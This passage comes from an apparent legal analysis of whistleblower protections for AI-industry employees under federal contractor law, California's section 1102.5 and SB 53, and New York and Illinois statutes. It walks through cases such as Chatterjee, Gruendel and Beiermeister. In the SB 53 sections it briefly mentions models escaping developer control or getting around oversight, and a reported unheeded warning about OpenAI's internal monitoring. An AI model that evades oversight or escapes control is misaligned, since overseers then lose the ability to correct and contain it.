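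A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand could give the Pentagon tester more to report. According to Vincent, it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the department about serious security incidents within 72 hours and about material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days. A company that failed to disclose such a problem would be breaking a rule related to its contract, and an employee could report the violation without having to prove a danger to the public.

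### When the company has lied to the agency

The False Claims Act covers a company that knowingly uses a false statement to get paid by the government. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, or 25 to 30 percent if it does not. An employee who suffers retaliation for trying to stop the fraud can sue directly in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. The Pentagon tester might qualify if the company charged for the model after assuring the department that its tests had found the model gave no meaningful help with weapons, knowing this was false. The assurance would also have to be material, meaning important enough to influence the government's decision to pay. A company that honestly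 warned the Pentagon would have made no false statement, and consumer sales involve no claim on public funds.

Not every report of misconduct at a federal contractor is legally protected. Venable's *Contractors Performing COVID-19 Relief Work Should Start Preparing for Whistleblower Complaints Now* (2020) describes an employee of the contractor AECOM who said he had lost his job for reporting, among other things, two travel violations by colleagues. The court dismissed his retaliation claim. The travel reports concerned colleagues' violations of a regulation and company policy, not fraud by AECOM against the government.

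### The bill to strengthen the contractor laws

The laws protecting contractor whistleblowers have gaps, and Senator Gary Peters's Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 874, would close several of them. Peters told the Senate in April 2026 that these whistleblowers had weaker protection than either federal or private-sector employees (Congressional Record, 2026). That is an overstatement for most private-sector employees, who have no general whistleblower protection. The House passed a similar bill, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

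| | Present law | S. 874 | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an order to break a law related to the contract | Not mentioned | Protected | Protected |
| Retaliation that a federal official directs | Allowed in some cases | Outside any official's authority | Outside any official's authority |
| Predispute arbitration clauses | Not mentioned | Cannot waive the employee's rights or choice of forum | Cannot waive the employee's rights or choice of forum |
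| Former employees who reported before they left | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered |
| Intelligence contractors | Excluded | Exclusion removed | Still excluded |

The row on federal officials concerns a loophole that lets a company retaliate if an official gives it a binding order within the official's authority. An official's request alone does not permit retaliation. Both bills would close this loophole and let agencies propose discipline for the official.

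An executive order of November 20, 2026, makes the loophole more worrying. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors must now notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and must withhold what the White House considers privileged. A company that fails to comply risks losing its contracts. The order does not mention employees or change either whistleblower law, so a tester can still write to a congressional committee, but managers who fear losing a contract have a new reason to resent the tester for doing so.

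The contracting company itself has less protection than its employees. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, says in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* that whistleblower law does not stop the government from canceling a company's contract for answering Congress. She also considers the order to alert the White House clearly unconstitutional.

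Neither bill would add a requirement that a reported danger relate to a contract. Both would put danger in its own clause in the civilian law, as the defense law does, which would slightly strengthen the consumer tester's reading. Neither would extend protection to employees of companies without federal contracts or grants.

The Senate passed S. 874 without objection on April 29, 2026. On May 21, it passed a successor, S. 4631, the same day Peters and Grassley introduced it (U.S. Senate, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026). The House approved its own bill by voice vote on July 20 (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The two chambers then had to settle their differences. One was the treatment of intelligence contractors (FedManager, *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections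 for Federal Contractors*).

The House debated S. 4631 on November 30. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the bill won a voice vote, but the House postponed the question after Representative Glenn Grothman objected that too few members were present. Grothman had moved the bill and spoken in its favor. No result of a later vote appears to have been published. The House schedule in Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) lists the bill "as amended", so if the House passed it, the Senate would have to approve it again.

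Congress has little time left to do that. National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) describes a final work period of three weeks, during which Congress must also address government funding, which runs out on December 12. If the two chambers have not agreed on a text when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to start again.

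## California's general whistleblower statute and SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry, whether or not their employer sells anything to the government, but it covers only reports about violations of law. Since January 2026, a second law, SB 53, has protected some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the state, so the two laws cover much of the AI industry.

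### Any employee, any violation of law

Section 1102.5 protects "any person employed by an employer, private or public", according to a workplace notice from CSUDH, a state university. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information they disclose reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The violation can concern anything from unpaid overtime to fraud, so the employee does not have to connect it to investors, which Sarbanes-Oxley requires, or to a federal contract.

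An employee can report a violation to any government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct it. The law does not list journalists among the permitted recipients. It also forbids company rules that would prevent such reports, and it protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal.

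Section 1102.5 gives more protection than the WPA to disclosures that employees make as part of their jobs. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) protects a report "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". A company tester therefore avoids the extra burden that the federal evaluator doing the same work may face.

An employee who is wrong about the law can also be protected if the belief was reasonable. A man named Contreras believed that his employer, Green Thumb, was violating the Equal Pay Act. He had misread the Act, but a jury found that he had reasonable cause for his belief. The trial judge overrode the verdict, and a California appeals court restored it in December 2025, according to Plaintiff Magazine (2026).

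The employee must still believe that someone broke a law. The tester in the hypothetical case thinks the model's release is lawful but dangerous, and so has no claim under section 1102.5 alone. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety testing.

### Proving the link, and the 90-day presumption

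The employee and the employer have the same burdens of proof as under the WPA, but courts took a long time to apply these rules consistently. According to Manatt's *California Supreme Court Sets Framework for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*, section 1102.5 had no rules of proof when the Legislature enacted it in 1984, so judges borrowed a test from federal discrimination cases. Under that test the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and the employee must then show that the reason is a pretext. The Legislature later wrote the more generous rules into section 1102.6, but some courts kept using the old test until the state supreme court unanimously rejected it in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022). (The case has no connection with Jackie Lawson's suit over mutual funds.)

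Since that ruling, an employee can win without proving that the employer's stated reason is false. A company with real complaints about someone's work can still lose if the report also contributed to the dismissal and the company cannot prove that it would have dismissed the employee for those complaints alone.

An employer that does prove this wins outright. Littler's *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* describes a case in which the jury awarded an employee no damages for this reason. He asked to be declared the winning party anyway, as employees in some discrimination cases can be, so that he could recover his legal fees, but the appeals court refused.

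SB 497, in force since January 2024, makes it easier to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. It creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023) explains that the employee then has to show only that the employer knew of the report and acted against them. The presumption is in a different section, 98.6. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 98.6* (2024) shows that this section also covers conduct protected by the chapter containing section 1102.5. The tester's six weeks would fall well within the 90 days.

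The California Chamber of Commerce and other employers' groups opposed the presumption, arguing that courts already took timing into account and that a gap of under 90 days proves little if, for example, the employee got a raise or promotion in between. The committee replied that an employer could still fire a worker caught stealing the day after making a complaint, because evidence of the theft would rebut the presumption.

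The example also suggests that the presumption is limited. By the committee's account, an employer can rebut it with evidence of a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee then again has to persuade the court that retaliation took place. The presumption probably helps most where the company has no record of dissatisfaction with the employee from before the report. A company with a file of critical performance reviews would already have evidence to rebut it.

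Employees can sue or complain to the state Labor Commissioner, whose office had a poor record before SB 497. CalMatters' *Reduce retaliation against workers* reports that only 9 of the 237 retaliation cases the office completed in 2021 ended in the worker's favor, and that 4,878 claims were waiting by April 2023. These figures suggest why an employee who can afford a lawyer would prefer to go to court, but they cover every kind of workplace retaliation, including disputes over wages, so they don't show how whistleblowers fare.

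An employee who wins under section 98.6 can get the job back, along with lost wages and benefits. The employer may also owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee under SB 497. That amount could matter to someone on an ordinary salary but would be a negligible expense for an AI company.

### Three disputed dismissals

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager in Google's research division, had to assess the commercial potential of a system that used AI to lay out computer chips. In April 2020, Google researchers released a paper that called the system's layouts "superhuman or comparable". Chatterjee (2023) alleges in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* that his own team's experiments showed commercial tools were competitive with Google's system. He also alleges that the researchers tuned Google's system for each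 design but left two rival tools on default settings, and that when one of those tools failed to finish a run, they counted the run as a win for Google.

Chatterjee came to believe that the paper was fraudulent and could mislead Alphabet's shareholders, as well as a company that sold a rival tool and was discussing a $120 million cloud computing deal with Google. His team recommended telling that company that its tool was competitive. He raised his concerns about the paper with his superiors, and when he concluded that the head of research would not correct it, he said he would go to Alphabet's chief executive and board. Google fired him in March 2022.

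A Google committee rejected a paper in which Chatterjee and others disputed the original paper's findings. Google later told the *New York Times* that it had "terminated" him "with cause", and it stood by the original paper, according to PYMNTS's *Google Fires Another AI Researcher*.

In July 2023, Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused to dismiss the case. He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in unlawful activity, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). Such a ruling decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. No verdict appears to have been reported since.

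Chatterjee alleges in his complaint that Google admitted, in a declaration filed with the court, that it had disciplined and then fired him for raising concerns about fraud. This is his lawyers' description of the declaration, and Google could answer that it objected to how he treated colleagues, not to his report. If the description is fair, Chatterjee has most of the proof of causation that employees usually lack, and the main question becomes whether he had reasonable cause to think that the paper broke the law. He cannot rely on the 90-day presumption, because Google fired him almost two years before it took effect.

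Robert Gruendel's case depends more on timing. He was head of product safety at Figure AI, a humanoid robot maker, and sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, two months after investors valued it at $39 billion. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He had warned them that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, 2025).

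Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. According to KMJournal, Gruendel says the company attributed the dismissal at the time to a vague change in business direction. If he can prove that, the change in explanation would be useful evidence, because courts and juries tend to distrust an employer whose reasons change. He wants a jury trial and punitive damages. The case was at an early stage in late 2025, and no later ruling appears to have been reported.

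Gruendel's claim also shows why lawyers try to describe a danger as a violation of law. Section 1102.5 protects a warning that a robot is strong enough to injure someone only if the employee reasonably believes that the danger breaks a safety rule or that the company has misled somebody about it. The lawsuit therefore also raises possible fraud. If a report qualifies, a dismissal days later would fall within the 90-day presumption, and Figure would need evidence to support its account of his performance.

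Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Sam Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence, and told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She calls the accusation "absolutely false" in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI says the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*.

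No lawsuit by Beiermeister appears to be public, and opposing a launch would not be enough to win one. She would need to have told someone on section 1102.5's list that she thought the launch would break a law, perhaps one that protects children. Whether the 90-day presumption applied would depend on when she last made such a report. OpenAI would then rely on the colleague's complaint. If its records showed that it had fired other executives over similar complaints, it might prove that it would have fired her anyway. That evidence is in personnel files, so press reports cannot settle the question.

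### What SB 53 adds for AI developers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and adds whistleblower protections to the Labor Code. The table compares these protections, as they appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), with section 1102.5.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's own protections |
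|---|---|---|
| Employers | All | Frontier developers |
| Employees | All | Those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Reports | Any violation of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The state Attorney General or a "federal authority" |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem |
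| Proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | The same |

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. In late January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. That list is probably out of date, since developers keep training larger models. xAI should now also count as large, because its revenue is combined with that of its owner, SpaceX.

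It is less clear which employees SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading might cover everyone who works on information security, because critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model when that access causes injury or loss of property. A narrow reading might cover only the team that handles catastrophic risks. The tester should qualify under either reading, because measuring whether a model helps with weapons is a way of assessing catastrophic risk. An engineer who only sees the same test results might not qualify.

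A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety without alleging any violation of law. The wording is close to the WPA's, but SB 53 adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

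- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some very serious harms. A model that helps a criminal carry out a cyberattack is outside the definition if the criminal directs it, however large the damage. A model likely to cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents is also outside it. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

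The numerical thresholds are also hard to apply. The Institute for Law & AI observes that an employee who expects 49 deaths would apparently not meet the threshold, and worries that it will discourage reports because nobody can calculate such risks precisely. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard helps somewhat, because the employee does not have to prove that the danger would exceed the threshold.

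Large frontier developers must also provide a way for covered employees to report these dangers anonymously within the company. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. If the warning about OpenAI's monitoring that executives reportedly rejected had been made through such a channel, the company would have had to share it with the board too.

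The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not forbid a company from trying to identify an employee who uses the channel, which may be easy if only a small safety team has access to it. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fires them.

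SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from entering into or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024 would break this rule if they stopped a safety researcher from reporting to the Attorney General. A ban on criticizing the company in public might still be lawful, because SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the public.

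A temporary injunction may be the most valuable remedy for an employee who has just lost a job. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider how retaliation might frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. A judge could in principle send a tester back to work during a case that might take years.

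The tester's remedies are less certain. SB 53 provides for attorney's fees, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes it for offering no compensatory or punitive damages and setting no time limit for claims. The Institute for Law & AI expects whistleblowers to be able to claim damages. SB 53 leaves remedies under other state laws in place, so an employee who reported a violation of law can also sue under section 1102.5. Remedies are least certain for an employee who reported only a danger that broke no law.

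The 90-day presumption may not apply to that person either. The Legislature put SB 53's protections in a new chapter 5.1 of the Labor Code, while section 98.6 names only chapter 5. The employee could argue that section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reads as covering any right under the Labor Code.

Neither law pays whistleblowers a reward like the SEC's. A California bill, AB 2021, proposed paying people who report privacy violations, but this would not have helped someone reporting a danger like the tester's.

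### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, far more people than the final law covers. The San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, replaced dozens of lines. A California Legislature analysis confirms that late amendments removed contractors, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

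The changes went against the advice of the state's experts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and commissioned a report on regulating advanced AI. The report, published in June 2025, recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The Signals Network, which had supported an early draft of SB 53, called the narrower coverage "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report.

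Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that cosponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of confidential information, and that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called its protection for reports of lawful dangers "a very bold new step". When the Public Press asked him about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details.

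An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended.

Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but it doesn't justify much of the narrowing. SB 53 protects confidential reports to the government and within the company, and exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. Section 1102.5 already lets ordinary employees send confidential information to the government when they report a violation, so excluding them from SB 53 mainly deters them from reporting dangers that break no law.

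A covered employee can report any violation of SB 53 before harm occurs, and the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm that has not yet happened. The Public Press therefore overstates the law's limits when it says that employees of AI companies generally have protection only after someone has suffered harm, except when they predict a catastrophe. The requirement of actual harm is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which affects what companies must report to the state and helps decide which employees are covered. Wiener's answer, that the law protects reports made "before or after" the harm, was closer to the text. The critics' better objections are that few people can report a danger that breaks no law and that the danger has to be enormous.

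### Safety commitments as law

Beyond its own whistleblower protections, SB 53 gives employees of AI companies more violations to report. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and deals with safety incidents. It must also "implement" and "comply with" that framework. If it doesn't, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

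AI companies had published such frameworks voluntarily for years, and failing to follow one was at most a broken promise, but it can now violate a state statute. Section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reports a violation of a state statute, and SB 53 confirms that employees outside the safety team keep this right.

Suppose a company's framework promises that it will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until an outside group has tested its safeguards. An accountant there sees from the invoices that the testing is due to start a month after the release. The accountant is not a covered employee under SB 53 and may know nothing about biology. But section 1102.5 would protect the accountant for reporting to the Attorney General or their manager that the company broke its framework. If the framework contained no such promise, the accountant could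 report the same facts and have no protection.

The accountant could also report other breaches of SB 53. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has missed either deadline can report it, which in practice would also mean reporting the incident.

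SB 53 closes part of the gap that securities law leaves, because it requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but it must describe what it redacted and why. A company that left out the tester's finding altogether would risk breaking the law, and any employee who knew could report the omission to a regulator.

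The same reasoning may apply to the warning that OpenAI's executives reportedly received before the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 requires a framework to cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had committed to monitoring that it was not doing, employees who told their managers so would have had a good argument that section 1102.5 protected them. Without such a commitment, they would have needed to show that there was a catastrophic risk and that they were covered employees.

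Much therefore depends on what a company promises. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must address but largely leaves the content to the company, and a promise to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, though employees who rely on an old version could still have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Because specific promises give employees more to report, the law could even lead companies to make fewer of them, although public criticism of vague frameworks may limit this. Congress could also override SB 53, in which case section 1102.5 would still protect whistleblowers, but there would be no SB 53 violations for them to report.

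A report about a broken commitment is also more likely to lead to action, because the Attorney General can sue a company that breaches its framework. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make a company change its behavior. The first official figures on employees' reports should come in 2027, when the Attorney General must start publishing an anonymized annual summary.

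### The tester's claim in California

If the tester works in California and the company is a frontier developer, SB 53 covers the tester's job. The law does not define "federal authority", but the term should include a federal agency. The Institute for Law & AI warns that it may not include members of Congress, so a tester who wrote to a senator would risk being unprotected. The federal contractor laws might not protect even the report to the agency, because it went to the wrong official.

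If the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people, the tester can report the danger even though the release is lawful. But help planning an equally deadly attack with ordinary explosives falls outside SB 53's definition unless the model also acts without human oversight or escapes control. The company could also argue that the help is "substantial" but not expert-level, or that an attacker could find much the same information online. The tester might be able to answer both arguments with data comparing people who used the model with people who used only a search engine.

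The tester must also show that the danger is specific, which could be as difficult as it is for the federal evaluator. The six weeks between the report and the dismissal help the tester prove that one caused the other, as much as they would under the WPA. SB 53 does not mention duty speech, but it defines covered employees by their responsibility for safety, so excluding what they report as part of that responsibility would make little sense.

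If the company is a large frontier developer and its framework ruled out releasing a model with this capability, the tester has a second, simpler claim. Section 1102.5 protects a report that the company violated its framework, regardless of the type of weapon or how many people it might kill, and the 90-day presumption applies. A careful tester would therefore read the framework before writing to the agency, and mention both the danger and the violation.

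A tester working on an AI developer's Pentagon projects might have less protection under SB 53. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from lawful federal activity. The tester may instead have a claim under the federal whistleblower law for defense contractor employees.

An outside evaluator who found the same danger while testing the model for the developer would have no claim against the developer under either California law. Section 1102.5 would bar the evaluator's own employer from retaliating if the report concerned a violation of law. If the danger involved no violation, the employer could fire the evaluator for reporting it, unless the employer was itself a frontier developer. A contractor who works full time for one company over a long period could argue in court that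 they are really an employee.

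## New York and Illinois, where reports of danger are protected

SB 53 protects only some employees of AI developers when they report a danger that breaks no law, and only if the danger is enormous. New York and Illinois protect private employees in every industry who report a danger that breaks no law, and don't require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Both states' laws use the WPA's phrase "substantial and specific danger", but until recently they protected only employees who also reported a violation of law.

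### How danger became enough

For decades, the phrase made it harder to win a claim under New York's law, section 740 of the Labor Law. The old text, which Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* reproduces, protected a report only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered the public. The one exception was health care fraud. In two 1989 rulings available on the legal database Leagle, New York courts rejected claims for lack of such a danger.

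Since 2022, New York law has protected an employee who reports an employer's practice that the employee "reasonably believes" either breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). The employee is protected even if that belief is mistaken.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* shows that the state's older law covered only violations of law reported to a government agency or in an official proceeding, so an employee who told only a manager had no protection. The General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* extended protection to internal reports and reports of danger, for claims arising or complaints filed on or after January 1, 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Whistleblower Act*, the employee now needs a "good faith belief" that the practice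 breaks a law or poses a danger "to employees, public health, or safety".

| | WPA | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Most federal civilian employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees, and contractors who are not truly independent |
| Belief | Reasonable | Reasonable | Good faith |
| Recipients | Almost anyone, including journalists | A supervisor or any public body, including members of Congress | A supervisor, officer or board member, a government agency, or an official proceeding |
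| Telling the employer first | Not required | Required before going to a public body, with five exceptions | Not required |
| Refusing to take part | Protected if the order would break the law | Protected for violations and dangers | Protected if taking part would break the law |
| Time limit | Three years to complain | Two years to sue | None in the Act itself |
| Where the claim starts | Usually the Special Counsel | Court, with a right to a jury | Court |

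Illinois sets the lowest standard for the employee's belief, which only has to be held in good faith. A tester who honestly misread data that any competent colleague would have read correctly could fail New York's reasonable-belief test, but might still be protected in Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a good-faith standard for AI legislation too. This would reassure people who are unsure of their own analysis, but it would also lead to more mistaken reports.

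New York's law is broader than the WPA in two ways that matter to safety staff. Like California's section 1102.5, it protects reports "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". It also lets an employee refuse to take part in something dangerous but lawful, such as signing off on a model's release. The Illinois Act has no wording on job duties, so a company there could try the same argument from *Willis* that a federal contractor could.

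### Proof and remedies

Neither state adopted the WPA's rules of proof. In New York the employer must have retaliated "because" of the report, and it has a defense if it acted on other grounds. In Illinois the defense works only if the employer acted "solely" on other grounds. Read literally, the Illinois rule is stricter on employers than the WPA, which excuses an agency that would have fired the person anyway. A company that dismissed someone partly for poor work and partly for a report could lose in Illinois even if it would have fired the employee for the poor work alone. But neither state requires the employer to prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, as the WPA does.

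Courts in both states can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. New York also allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton. Its law covers lost "other remuneration" as well as wages and benefits, which gives an AI employee an argument for recovering unvested equity. Illinois law provides "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", with up to $10,000 in liquidated damages and a $10,000 penalty that goes to the employee. The Illinois attorney general can also subpoena records and sue the employer, which helps people who can't afford a lawyer.

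Illinois has one worrying exception, which is that retaliation does not include anything an employer does at the "express and specific direction or request of the federal government". The federal contractor laws excuse a company only if an official gives it a binding order, but in Illinois a request is enough. If a federal official wanted a model released quickly and asked its developer to dismiss a tester, the tester would have no claim under the Act.

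Both states' laws are weak on non-disclosure agreements. New York's Section 740 has no provision on them. Illinois forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting violations to the government, but the legislature did not extend this ban to reports of danger. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such wording probably doesn't cover an individual agreement that isn't part of a wider company policy.

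### New York's duty to tell the employer

An employee in New York who wants to go to a public body must first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. The employee can skip this step in five situations:

- the danger to the public is imminent and serious
- the employee reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence or conceal the practice
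- the practice could endanger a child
- the employee reasonably believes that someone would come to physical harm
- the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act

There is a decent case for this rule. A manager can delay a release within an afternoon, while an agency may need weeks to understand the report. The law also protects the internal report, so the company can't legally fire the employee for making it.

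The statute does not define a reasonable opportunity. An employee who learns on Wednesday that the company will release a dangerous model on Friday has to guess whether two days is enough, and one who guesses wrong can lose protection for the report to the agency. The fifth exception will probably be the most useful at AI companies, where managers often see test results before anyone thinks of reporting outside the company.

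### What the two states' AI laws add

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 1, 2027, contains no whistleblower protections. The earlier version in New York State Senate's *A. 6453* would have protected employees who told the developer or the attorney general about a substantial risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It would have protected them "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law" and counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks as employees.

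Legislators removed the section before the bill passed. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, explained that existing labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Section 740 provides most, but not all, of the protection that the original section would have provided. It is broader in some respects because it has no threshold of 100 victims. But it covers only people who work for pay, which leaves out unpaid advisers, and only the practices of their own employer. It protects a self-employed tester whom the developer hires directly, but probably not an employee of an outside testing firm who reports the developer's model, because the danger comes from another company. The original section would have barred the testing firm from retaliating. It also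 would not have required people to tell the employer first, and it would have forbidden developers to prevent a protected report.

The final text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still helps employees indirectly. As in California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a breach is a violation that any employee can report under section 740. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will also take reports of critical safety incidents from the public, though it does not have to review them. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened, so a tester's finding about what a model could do would not usually qualify.

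New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but other New York law does protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely", which would badly mislead an employee who took it to describe New York law as a whole.

Illinois also put whistleblower terms in its AI law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law prohibits retaliation and requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires much the same process, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois version as an advance. Covered employees can also use Illinois's Workplace Rights Hotline, which is a more distinctive feature.

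Lawyers disagree about when these terms start. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) gives January 1, 2028, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) says most of the law takes effect a year earlier. The general Whistleblower Act applies in the meantime. It would also probably stay in force under a draft federal bill, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), that would suspend state laws on AI development but exempt laws of general applicability.

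### New York's invitation to AI employees

On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. Her alert named no company or investigation, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

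James invited reports of danger, but the laws her office cited are about violations. Those laws are the RAISE Act, a state data-security law called the SHIELD Act, and the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is less clear what she could do about a model that is dangerous but breaks no law, though she can at least pass a warning to another agency or to legislators.

The invitation also leaves section 740's conditions in place. An employee who uses the portal without first telling a supervisor, and who fits none of the five exceptions, may have no claim if the company finds out and retaliates. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, since the employee must show that the company acted because of a report it was not supposed to know about.

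On November 17, James announced a unit of lawyers to enforce New York's AI laws. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI (Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026). In October, the New York City Council was considering a proposal from its speaker, Julie Menin, to give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*).

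### Whether a danger standard floods the courts

Critics of a general danger standard fear that it would swamp courts with weak claims. The worry has some basis. Almost any product can hurt somebody, so an employee who expects to be fired could raise a vague safety concern and then call the dismissal retaliation. It would be harder for that employee to invent a breach of a particular rule.

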